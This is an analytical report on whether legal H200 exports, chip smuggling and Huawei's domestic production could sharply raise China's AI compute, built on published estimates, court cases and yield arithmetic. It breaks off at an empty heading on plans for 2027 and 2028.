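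A large increase in the computing power a country adds in one year can be a much smaller increase in its total. Suppose China has chips equivalent to one million H200s and expects to add the equivalent of 400,000 this year. An extra million would multiply the year's additions by 3.5, but it would raise the year-end total from 1.4 million to 2.4 million, only 1.7 times as much. A laboratory that can use its old chips alongside the new ones should plan around the lower multiple.

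The percentages also depend heavily on how many chips China can make. IAPS cites estimates of 227,400 to 606,400 Hopper-equivalents a year. At the low end, 900,000 H200s would raise annual additions by almost 400 per cent, and at the high end by about 150 per cent. McGuire's two forecasts also use very different baselines. For the three-million-chip forecast, McGuire deliberately assumes high Chinese production of two million Huawei chips, worth about 1.3 million H200s on paper. Against that baseline, one million H200s would add about 77 per cent. The 250 per cent figure implies domestic additions of only about 400,000.

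Part of the case depends on a single company having enough chips. IAPS calculates that 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much computing power as Colossus 2, the data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, had in March 2026. McGuire imagines Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance with 750,000 each, enough for any of them to build a data centre almost three times as powerful as the original Colossus. Even Tencent's US licences, for 150,000 chips, fall well short of either number, so Beijing would have to arrange for several buyers to pool their chips.

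The argument for speed is strongest for inference. IAPS estimates that DeepSeek could theoretically serve more than 800 million users a month with 100,000 H200s, using a model it already has. Training takes longer. All these forecasts count the chips China buys as compute it already has, and none includes an estimate of the time between delivery and a finished model, so the speed of any gain in capability is an assumption.

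### The purchases that Beijing limited

The forecasts also assumed that Beijing would let companies buy the chips. In October 2025 the Institute for Progress predicted that China's import restrictions would probably be short-lived or be narrowed, and the Council called the refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". Instead, the Chinese government told customs to block H200s and warned companies not to buy them unless necessary, according to BISI's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China*. Deliveries through November 2026 fell far short of every export scenario.

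The institutes correctly predicted demand from the companies, which had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026. But they underestimated how much weight the government would give to protecting Chinese chipmakers. Michael Horowitz, another of the Council's experts, did warn in December 2025 that China might reject the offer.

No large inflow of chips took place, so Beijing's decision doesn't refute the claim that one would help. The decision might be indirect evidence against a very big gain, since a government that expected 900,000 chips to bring its laboratories level with America's would have had a strong reason to let them in. But officials were prepared to admit some H200s for training, which suggests they saw real value in them. They may also have overestimated how quickly Chinese factories could make up the shortfall, a possibility McGuire raises but considers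 less likely than a negotiating ploy.

Delay weakens the case. The Council estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. At that rate, a fixed batch of chips, such as the H200s in Hong Kong, loses about three-quarters of its value relative to the frontier for every year in storage. Khan and colleagues expected Hopper chips to remain useful for frontier training through 2026, because earlier generations had lasted about four years.

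## The case that little would change at the frontier

Some people doubt that a large delivery of chips would improve China's best models much. One group thinks Chinese laboratories can now compete without American hardware. Another thinks the chips would be very useful, but mostly for running existing models rather than training better ones.

### Nvidia's argument that China has enough chips

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has lobbied for years for freer chip sales to China. In April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether more chips would let China train a model like Mythos, which Anthropic had just withheld from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws. Huang answered that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a fairly ordinary amount of hardware, and that China already had plenty of the same kind.

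Huang reasoned that AI work divides well among many processors, so a laboratory with weak chips can use four or ten times as many. He said China had cheap electricity and fully powered data centres standing empty, and that Huawei had sold millions of chips. He added that China's researchers, about half the world's total, were making up the rest of the difference with better algorithms.

Some of Huang's comparisons are too generous to China. He called chips made with the older 7-nanometre process used in Chinese factories "essentially Hopper", but TSMC makes the H200 with a more advanced process. When Patel said that Huawei's 910C had only a third to a half of the H200's performance, Huang replied that Huawei's customers use twice as many, which works only if the factories can make twice as many. He also compared a tenfold gain from algorithms with a 25 per cent annual improvement in chips,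 but left out the growing number of chips that companies buy. Genewein and colleagues estimate growth rates at which hardware and investment together contribute slightly more than algorithms.

Nvidia has an interest in this argument, since Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion. Mueller, who is outside the company, makes a related argument in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, saying that the controls push Chinese firms towards local suppliers and so create the rival Washington fears. Huang told Congress much the same in December, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). But in written testimony two days later, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he also said that America should always be able to get more of the most advanced chips than any other country, which suggests that he thinks chips still matter.

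His position makes more sense as a claim about a threshold. If China already has enough compute to train a dangerous model, refusing to sell it more prevents nothing and loses Nvidia a market. Patel denied that such a threshold exists, arguing that every extra chip helps train a slightly better model or run more copies of it. The threshold would also have to keep rising, because the Council on Foreign Relations estimates that frontier training runs grow about fourfold a year.

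### Why Beijing would rather wait

*Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, explains why China's government might turn chips down even if its laboratories want them. In the early 2000s, China refused to let Visa and Mastercard handle domestic payments, although the Chinese company UnionPay had a worse network. Merchants put up with worse service for years while UnionPay caught up. The commentary argues that Beijing is making the same choice with AI, accepting somewhat weaker models now to get excellent Chinese chips later.

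Washington's reversals over the H20 in 2025 also gave Beijing good reason to distrust the supply. Wang and Delach, in *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, surveyed Chinese official media and commentary on the H200 and found two further worries. One was security. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in the H20, which Nvidia denied. The other was dependence on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, because the more code Chinese developers write for it, the harder it is for them to move to Huawei's equivalent.

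*To Buy or Not to Buy?*, a Geopolitechs newsletter article on the Chinese debate, reports that the prominent media commentator Hu Xijin called the H200 offer an open strategy to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. He was right about the motive, as *The biggest fear in the AI race* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that White House officials wanted to keep approved Chinese buyers about 18 months behind the best hardware and "hooked" on US technology.

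All this makes an inflow less likely, but it is weak evidence about what an inflow would do. Brookings concedes that Chinese models are months behind because of limited compute, and that the companies would be delighted to have more American chips. Its stronger claim, that China doesn't need them, rests partly on DeepSeek's V4, a near-frontier model optimised for Huawei's Ascend chips. But running a finished model is much easier than training one, so V4 is better evidence about inference than about training the next frontier model.

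Forecasts of Chinese self-sufficiency can mislead too, because a country can supply most of its own chips and still leave its laboratories short of compute. One of the Chinese articles translated in ChinaTalk's *H200s Sale* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that China supplied 34 per cent of its own AI chips in 2024 and would supply 82 per cent by 2027. A country that makes 340,000 chips and imports 660,000 supplies 34 per cent of its own. If its imports fell to 75,000 and its production stayed the same, it would supply 82 per cent but get less than half as many chips in total.

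Brookings also suggests that Beijing cares less about having the best model than about spreading good ones through the economy. Chinese models cost about a sixth as much per unit of text as American ones, by some estimates, and a few months' lag may hardly matter for many business uses. But that goal would be a poor reason to refuse chips, because serving millions of businesses takes a lot of inference compute.

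### The Chinese case for buying

Many people in China's industry wanted the H200. According to Geopolitechs, representatives of cloud companies told the magazine Caixin that domestic chips were only as good as the H20 and that China was still short of compute for training large models. The telecommunications commentator Xiang Ligang disagreed, saying that there had been no shortage after China stopped buying the H20 and that some computing centres were underused.

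Both accounts could be true of the same country. Somala's *Ban the H20* quotes An Lin, an Alibaba Cloud researcher, who observed that many of China's advertised 10,000-chip clusters are in fact disconnected chips spread across different places. Such chips can sit idle while a laboratory cannot find one large cluster. H200 server prices had tripled by October 2026, which also favours the cloud companies' account.

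Engineers had reason to prefer the H200 because they had already written software for Hopper chips and because, according to a ChinaTalk article, Nvidia and Chinese chips are hard to combine in a single pool for training. A laboratory with 20,000 H800s that buys 20,000 H200s could therefore build one cluster of 40,000 chips. If it buys Huawei chips instead, it may end up with two separate clusters, even if the country's total processing power rises by the same amount. This isn't a problem for inference, since each group of chips can serve its own users.

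Supporters of buying also doubted that imports would ruin Chinese chipmakers. Wu Zihao, a chip executive who once worked at TSMC, estimated that Chinese cloud companies needed at least 4 million chips. Cambricon, a leading domestic supplier, expected to ship about 150,000 in 2026, less than 4 per cent of that. Huawei shipped far more, but mainly to a government programme that Nvidia couldn't sell to. Analysts quoted in Cao's *Why Nvidia's H200 is unlikely to derail chip ambitions of China's Huawei* also thought demand was large enough for both imported and domestic chips. Wu did worry, however, that dependence on Nvidia's software might eventually become irreversible.

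Asia Times reported that some commentators proposed to "walk on two legs" by training on H200s while continuing to develop domestic chips. Beijing later came close to this by admitting limited numbers of H200s for training. The fear that imports would crowd out Chinese chips is also evidence that buyers preferred H200s, since they could not otherwise take sales from Huawei.

### Efficiency makes each chip worth more

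In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek's cheap models startled American investors, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that "scarcity fosters innovation". Engineers who can't simply add chips have to find better methods. The main argument against concluding that chips no longer matter comes from the same commentary, which predicts that China will eventually make leading chips of its own and then have both the hardware and the efficient algorithms.

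Effective compute is the amount of hardware multiplied by how efficiently it is used, so a laboratory that has become efficient gains more from each new chip. In Somala's example for inference, China has a fifteenth of America's hardware but gets 30 times as much work from each unit, so it can do twice as much inference as America (30 ÷ 15). If China's hardware then grew fivefold, it could do ten times as much.

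The factor of 30 is very optimistic. Somala bases it on DeepSeek's R1 costing about 27 times less than OpenAI's o1, and if that comparison uses list prices, part of the difference is OpenAI's profit margin. American laboratories can also copy methods that DeepSeek publishes. If they copied all of them, China would lose its efficiency advantage and again have a fifteenth of America's capacity. The chips would still help China in proportion to their number, so copying weakens the claim that efficiency has replaced hardware more than it weakens the case for buying them.

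Abundance might make Chinese engineers less inventive over time, as Brookings' argument implies. A single delivery wouldn't make them forget what they already know.

### Why memory makes a chip good at inference

The other group of sceptics accepts that chips matter and asks where they would go. The H20 shows why inference is a likely answer.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor has to read the model's parameters and the key-value cache from memory. The cache stores intermediate results that let the model take account of earlier text, and it grows with the length of the conversation. Reading takes much longer than the arithmetic. Somala estimates that chips use only about 10 per cent of their processing speed when they generate text, compared with 30 to 50 per cent in training.

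Serving many users together is more efficient because the processor can read the parameters once and produce a token for each user. The number of users it can serve together depends on how many caches fit in memory. For example, a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each fills 70 gigabytes and needs about 140 billion operations per token. The table gives the theoretical limits for running this model on one chip, ignoring practical losses.

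| | H20 | H200 | H200 relative to H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 141 | 1.5 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Speed on 8-bit numbers (trillion operations a second) | 296 | 1,979 | 6.7 |
| Tokens a second, one user with a 1-gigabyte cache | 56 | 68 | 1.2 |
| Tokens a second, memory full of 1-gigabyte caches | 1,080 | 2,420 | 2.2 |
| Tokens a second, caches of 0.1 gigabytes | 2,110 | 14,100 | 6.7 |

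With one user, the H20 is nearly as good as the H200, because memory speed limits both. If each user's cache takes 1 gigabyte, the H20 has room for 26 users and the H200 for 71, and the H200 produces 2.2 times as many tokens in total. Even then, the H200's much greater processing speed makes no difference. Total processing performance therefore badly understates how well the H20 handles long conversations.

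The last row shows the effect of shrinking the cache with an efficient algorithm. According to Somala, DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention cuts the cache's size by more than 90 per cent by storing a compressed version. Memory is then no longer the limit, and the H200 regains its full advantage of 6.7 times. The H20's output roughly doubles, but the H200's rises almost sixfold. In this example, an algorithm that helps a laboratory use weak chips makes the better chip even more valuable.

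### More customers and the same best model

*China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, makes the clearest argument that gains would appear in how widely AI is used rather than at the frontier. It compares chips to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many products or sell them everywhere. RAND puts the US share of compute at 77 per cent and China's at 12 per cent, and notes that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models.

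As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose world compute is 100 units, of which the United States has 77 and China has 12, and one frontier training run takes 7.7 units, a tenth of the American total. China could match that run by using almost two-thirds of its compute, but it would have only 4.3 units left for experiments, other models and customers, while the United States would have 69.3. If China's compute then doubled and the run stayed the same size, China would have 16.3 units left over, nearly four times as much as before. It could serve its best model to far more people, but the model itself would be no better.

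Past use also suggests that little would change at the frontier. In 2024, Chinese data centres used 57.6 per cent of their accelerator chips for inference and 33 per cent for training, according to figures in an article translated by ChinaTalk. Executives at leading American laboratories told Albergotti that their main worry about H200 sales was that Chinese companies would build data centres around the world and undercut them on price. White House officials thought the volumes would be too small for that, and deliveries through November 2026 support their view.

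Running more copies of the same models could still matter a great deal. RAND describes AI systems as virtual employees, whose number depends on the compute available to run them. On security, Patel said that a million copies of an AI hacker are much more dangerous than a thousand. The capability gap would not reflect that increase in copies at all.

RAND's example assumes that a restricted country can set aside enough chips for one competitive training run. RAND's commentary predicted that Chinese models would match American ones during 2025, but in June 2026 Brookings placed them several months behind and attributed the gap to a lack of compute. RAND also warned that the controls might have more effect as clusters grew, since matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 Huawei 910Cs. Once a frontier training run needs more chips than a Chinese laboratory can gather, extra chips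 directly affect how good its best model can be.

### Inference also produces training data

Even chips that only run models can improve the next model. In reinforcement learning, a model runs inference to attempt many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Somala describes a loop in which reasoning models write high-quality synthetic data, developers use it to train stronger models, and those models write better data.

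More inference is especially useful on hard problems. If a model solves a problem once in 100 tries, ten independent attempts have about a 10 per cent chance of producing a correct answer to learn from, and 100 attempts have about a 63 per cent chance. A laboratory with ten times as many chips can therefore train on problems from which it would previously have learned almost nothing.

The method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It also needs the same chips that serve paying customers, and a company that has just had to close subscriptions may well put those customers first. But it makes the division between training chips and inference chips much less clear than export rules or import quotas suggest. An H20 that would be a poor choice for the main training run could generate attempts overnight, as could a Huawei chip.

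### Facts that would decide between the forecasts

McGuire, Khan and colleagues expect a large gain where Huang and Brookings see little need for American chips and RAND expects the effect mostly in deployment. Their disagreement comes down to a few questions that have factual answers:

- How many chips can Chinese factories make, and would imports add to them or replace them? If Huawei could soon meet the demand, imports would only bring forward compute that China was about to have anyway.
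- Do methods developed on small clusters work as well on much larger ones? If they don't, efficiency and new chips multiply less than the formula suggests.
- How much better does a model get with four or ten times the compute? A small improvement would favour the sceptics even if a laboratory used every new chip for training.
- How would companies divide the chips between customers, reinforcement learning and the next large model? The more they give to customers, the less the best model improves.
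- How long would it take to turn a delivery into a finished model? If it takes more than a year, the leading laboratories will have moved on, and most of the early benefit will have come from inference.

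## How much smuggling could add, and how fast

Smuggled chips avoid the approvals that legal H200s need from both Washington and Beijing. In 2025, smuggling probably brought China several times as much processing power as legal Nvidia imports did. The estimates are very uncertain because most of this trade goes undetected.

### Estimates for 2024 and 2025

Analysts usually measure smuggling in H100-equivalents, which are the same as H200-equivalents because the two chips share a processor.

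Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald's CNAS report *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Fist and Grunewald simulated the trade many times, varying the assumed number of intermediaries and the size of their orders. As a check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s. They consider these data unreliable, and several sellers may have been advertising the same chips. ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria later extended their estimate to 2025.

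Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled compute totalled 660,000 H200-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about as much compute as xAI had at the time.

The table compares these estimates with other sources of supply, all in H200-equivalents.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled: Fist and Grunewald (2024), Zakaria (2025) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | – |
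| Smuggled: Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) | – |
| Legal Nvidia imports | about 164,000 (H20) | about 56,000 (H20) | about 80,000 (H200, to 25 October) |
| Chinese production | – | up to 160,000 (Huawei only) | 227,000–606,000 (forecasts) |

The H20 figures are approximate. Epoch AI calculates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 ban, equivalent to about 220,000 H200s. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of them in the last quarter before the ban, so about a quarter of the total counts toward 2025. The Huawei figure is based on assumed production of 200,000 Ascend 910Cs, the most that US officials thought the company could make in 2025. None of the smuggling estimates covers 2026.

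### How Epoch AI reached its total

Epoch AI combined two separate estimates, one of which starts from known cases. Court documents and press investigations describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equivalent to 282,000 H200s, though some may never have reached China. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the chips arrived in one of the two largest cases, and between none and all in the other. Using the midpoint of each range reduces the total to about 190,000 H200-equivalents. Epoch AI also treats the reports as about 80 per cent accurate, which reduces it to about 150,000.

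The estimate also has to include undetected smuggling. Epoch AI's central assumption is that the known cases are a quarter of the total, which would put the total at about 600,000. By the same simplified arithmetic, the total would be 190,000 if 80 per cent of smuggling were detected and 1.5 million if 10 per cent were. The full model, which draws all these values at random, has a median of 530,000. Epoch AI based its central assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

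The other estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, mostly selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. With similar assumptions for 2025, this method gives a total of 700,000 chips for the two years.

The three analyses reach similar results, but they aren't independent, because Epoch AI adapted its dealer calculation from Fist and Grunewald, and Zakaria started from Fist and Grunewald's figures. Customs records provide a better check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If smuggled servers explain the whole $3.2 billion gap, they held around 180,000 H200-equivalents, at about $17,700 each. Some of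 the gap could be ordinary recording error, but a figure this large for one route makes the lowest estimates harder to believe.

### The largest cases

Most of the known volume comes from two cases, both involving companies in Southeast Asia. The table converts dollar values using the prices in Epoch AI's list of cases.

| Case | Reported quantity | H200-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | $2.5 billion of servers, 2024–25 | up to 141,000 |
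| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | up to 111,000 |
| California company owner | More than $300 million of servers | about 17,000 |
| Singapore fraud case | $390 million of transactions | about 16,000 |
| Taiwan indictment | 130 B300 servers, of which 74 reached China | about 1,300 for the 74 |

In the Supermicro case, announced in March 2026, US prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer and that many of them went to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that one defendant, Willy Sun, pleaded guilty in November and another, Supermicro co-founder Wally Liaw, pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged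 Supermicro or Nvidia.

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips and that Nvidia could locate about 86,000 of them. *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) reports that on 8 December 2026 prosecutors linked Megaspeed to the Supermicro case. They charged a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao, with financing server purchases for Megaspeed and helping to ship the servers to China. In April, Epoch AI had treated the two companies' chips as separate. If some of Megaspeed's missing chips were in the Supermicro servers, Epoch AI's list counts them twice.

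The other cases are much smaller. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* covers the arrest in California, and Fortune (2025) reports that Singapore charged three men with misleading server suppliers about who would use the equipment. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, in August 2026. The smallest case, in Florida, involved 400 older A100s, equivalent to only 126 H200s.

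### How quickly supply can grow

The Supermicro case shows how fast a large smuggling channel can move servers. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At the average price per H200-equivalent for the whole case, that is about 29,000 H200-equivalents in roughly three weeks, more than ByteDance and Tencent together had received legally by August 2026.

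High prices give smugglers a strong reason to expand. Epoch AI finds that smuggled equipment can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. One Chinese customer ordered servers with 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. Nvidia also makes far more chips than smugglers could use, since all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 provided only about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute.

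Smuggling gives buyers access to newer chips than they can buy legally. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip that the US bars from China, was widely available there in mid-2025, according to Reuters' *$1 Bil Worth of Nvidia AI GPUs Smuggled into China* (2025). One distributor quoted in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* said there was no shortage. The shift to Blackwell greatly increased the total processing power smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, while their combined processing power tripled.

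### What limits a wave

Most dealers handle small quantities. One told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. C4ADS found 50 shipments between 2023 and 2025 worth $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is about the price of one eight-chip server. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips over about six months.

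A laboratory would need 40 orders of 250 chips to build a cluster of 10,000. It might get several chip generations and servers from different manufacturers, and would still need enough matching network equipment to connect them. It also couldn't count on Nvidia for repairs or technical help. These problems matter less for inference or small experiments. Smuggling through small dealers is therefore better at increasing a country's total compute than at supplying its largest training run.

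A few large channels could get around this problem. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90 per cent of the processing power in Epoch AI's list, and either could have supplied a big cluster if most of its chips had gone to one customer. But large channels are easier to find, and losing one can remove a big share of the supply. Epoch AI thinks recent action against several major operations may have reduced the flow.

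### Does smuggling fall when legal sales open?

Customers might switch to smuggled chips when legal sales stop and switch back when they resume. The net gain from looser controls would then be smaller than the number of chips sold legally. For example, if 900,000 legal H200s replaced all the smuggling in Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025, China would gain only 420,000 H200-equivalents a year.

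The timing of past bans fits the first half of the theory. Washington announced in October 2023 that it would bar the A800 and H800. Gregory Allen of CSIS told Congress in written testimony that there was no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia smuggling before that month, but that big H100 operations were running by early 2024. By the middle of that year, journalists had spoken to people in eight smuggling networks, each with deals worth more than $100 million. After Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, the Financial Times found that smugglers brought in at least $1 billion of chips in three months. Epoch AI converts this to about 44,000 H200-equivalents. Some of these chips may also be counted in the Supermicro case.

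Still, the bans probably weren't the only cause. Nvidia was making more H100s in 2024, and smugglers began to supply B200s in April 2025, just as the H20 ban began. The buyer in the Supermicro case had been ordering servers since 2024. Smuggling also rose by more than legal imports fell. Between 2024 and 2025, legal H20 imports fell by about 108,000 H200-equivalents, while smuggling rose by about 320,000 in Epoch AI's central estimates. Part of that increase is assumed, because Epoch AI's dealer calculation allows for larger sales during the ban.

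There is less evidence that smuggling falls when legal sales open. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to drop when Washington lifted the H20 ban in July 2025. But H20 sales barely resumed, and Epoch AI doesn't know whether the illegal trade then recovered. The January 2026 decision to allow H200 exports provides little evidence either way, since Chinese companies received almost none of the chips until August. Illegal exports apparently continued after the United States relaxed its rules, according to Dent (2026) in *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*.

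The Taiwanese case involved B300s, which the relaxed rules still keep out of China. A large legal supply of H200s would probably take customers away from dealers in smuggled H100s and H200s, but buyers who want Blackwell chips would still have to smuggle them or rent them abroad. Beijing's limits on H200 imports also leave some demand for smuggled Hopper chips, whatever Washington allows.

### How smuggling affects the size of a jump

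In Epoch AI's central estimate, smugglers brought an average of 40,000 H200-equivalents a month into China in 2025. If they doubled that rate for a year, they would bring in an extra 480,000, about a quarter of the compute China had at the end of 2025, but the chips would arrive over many months and probably go to many different buyers.

Past smuggling also means that new legal imports would increase China's compute by a smaller proportion. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H200-equivalents at the end of 2025 from legal imports and its own factories. Adding 900,000 H200s would multiply that stock by 1.75. If China also had 660,000 smuggled H200-equivalents, the same addition would multiply its total by only about 1.5. With 1.6 million smuggled, the top of Epoch AI's range, it would multiply the total by 1.3.

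## How fast domestic chip production could grow

China's own factories could also suddenly add to its supply of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, will make the equivalent of about 880,000 H200s in 2026. That is almost twice Epoch's central estimate for all the compute smuggled in 2025. But much of Huawei's output still depends on foreign parts, and stocks of those parts are running out.

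### From a wafer to a working system

Production starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's biggest contract chipmaker, prints circuits on the wafer with lithography machines and cuts it into rectangular logic dies, which do the arithmetic. Defects ruin some dies, and the share that work is called the yield. Memory makers stack thin memory dies into high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging company then mounts the logic dies and the HBM on a layer of dense wiring to make a finished chip. Epoch AI assumes this takes five months from the start of the wafer. Huawei links the finished chips into systems. Its CloudMatrix 384 contains 384 chips, and the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the fourth quarter of 2026, contains 8,192.

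Yield falls quickly as dies get larger. If defects land at random, yield equals e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per unit area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a 70 per cent yield. At the same defect density, the yield would be 35 per cent for a 400 mm² die and 12 per cent for an 800 mm² die. This is probably why Huawei replaced the 910C's two dies of about 665 mm² with two of about 400 mm² in the Ascend 950.

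Annual output then follows from

chips per year = 12 × wafers per month × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip.

A wafer has room for about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres. If SMIC used 10,000 wafers a month for the Ascend 950, the result would be

12 × 10,000 × 143 × 0.35 ÷ 2 ≈ 3.0 million chips a year.

On paper, those chips equal 1.5 million H200s. The same wafers would produce only about 850,000 of the older 910Cs, equal to 680,000 H200s, because fewer of the larger dies fit on a wafer and a smaller share of them work. In this example, the 950's smaller dies more than double the compute that SMIC gets from each wafer, even though each chip has less processing power. The Council on Foreign Relations took that lower processing power as a possible sign that Chinese factories were struggling, and they may well have been.

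The yield here is illustrative, and SMIC's true yield could be much lower. Its capacity is also uncertain. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put SMIC's advanced capacity at nearly 50,000 wafers a month in 2025, with new lines coming in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing. Huawei has to share those lines with other customers.

### What Huawei made in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department predicted that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei alone made 800,000, close to the 805,000 that SemiAnalysis projected in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*.

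Huawei's Ascend shipments show little about how fast Chinese factories can expand, because dies made by TSMC could in principle have supplied all of them. Huawei shipped about 1.3 million Ascends in 2024 and 2025 combined, and it had obtained about 2.9 million dies from TSMC despite the export controls. SemiAnalysis calculated that those dies were enough for 800,000 single-die 910Bs and 1.05 million two-die 910Cs. Chinese firms had also bought about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted its export in December 2024.

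Epoch AI estimated how many chips each source of memory could support in 2026. The last column converts those estimates into computing power, using the chips' theoretical speeds.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H200-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
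| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The number of chips nearly doubles from 2025, but their combined processing power rises less. Huawei's 2025 output equalled at most 640,000 H200s, so processing power could rise by as little as 40 per cent.

Reports from late 2026 suggest that even this total is too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese manufacturer was making HBM in volume by 25 November, although Huawei was shipping HBM under its own brand without naming a supplier. *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (中财网, 2026) cites analysts who confirmed the target of about 750,000 for the 950PR but expected the 950DT in volume only at the end of 2026 or in early 2027. If Huawei made no 950DTs in 2026, its total would fall to about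 720,000 H200-equivalents.

Other Chinese designers, including Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba, are also expanding. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80 per cent of China's AI compute production, which would put the other designers' output at about 220,000 H200-equivalents and the national total at 1.1 million. That total is far higher than the 227,000 to 606,000 in the forecasts IAPS used. Importing 900,000 H200s would therefore raise the compute China adds in a year by about 80 per cent, rather than the 150 to 400 per cent those forecasts implied.

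### Why memory is the tightest limit in 2026

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the bottleneck in September 2025. The shortage has since worsened. In November 2026, *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that Huawei had asked some customers to find their own memory because Chinese manufacturers couldn't make enough. A broker in Shenzhen said the price of a unit of HBM3E, the type in the H200, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year.

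Huawei's designs also reflect the shortage. The company gave the 950PR slower memory and aimed it at prefill, the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's prompt. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory bandwidth. The 950PR makes up half of the chips in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate and is poorly suited to other work, a limitation that the total in H200-equivalents doesn't show.

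Wafers are scarce too. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) consider SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate problem for China's chip industry than the industry's ability to design chips. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC used 93.7 per cent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices.

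A rough calculation suggests that Huawei would run out of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before it runs out of wafers, unless yields are very low. Epoch AI's figure of 1.07 million Ascend 950s implies 2.14 million working dies. At a yield of 35 per cent, SMIC would use about 3,500 wafers a month to make them, or 7 per cent of its estimated advanced capacity in 2025. At a yield of 10 per cent, it would need about 12,500 a month, or a quarter of that capacity. A smaller designer with lower priority at SMIC could run out of wafers first.

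### Plans for 2027 and 2028

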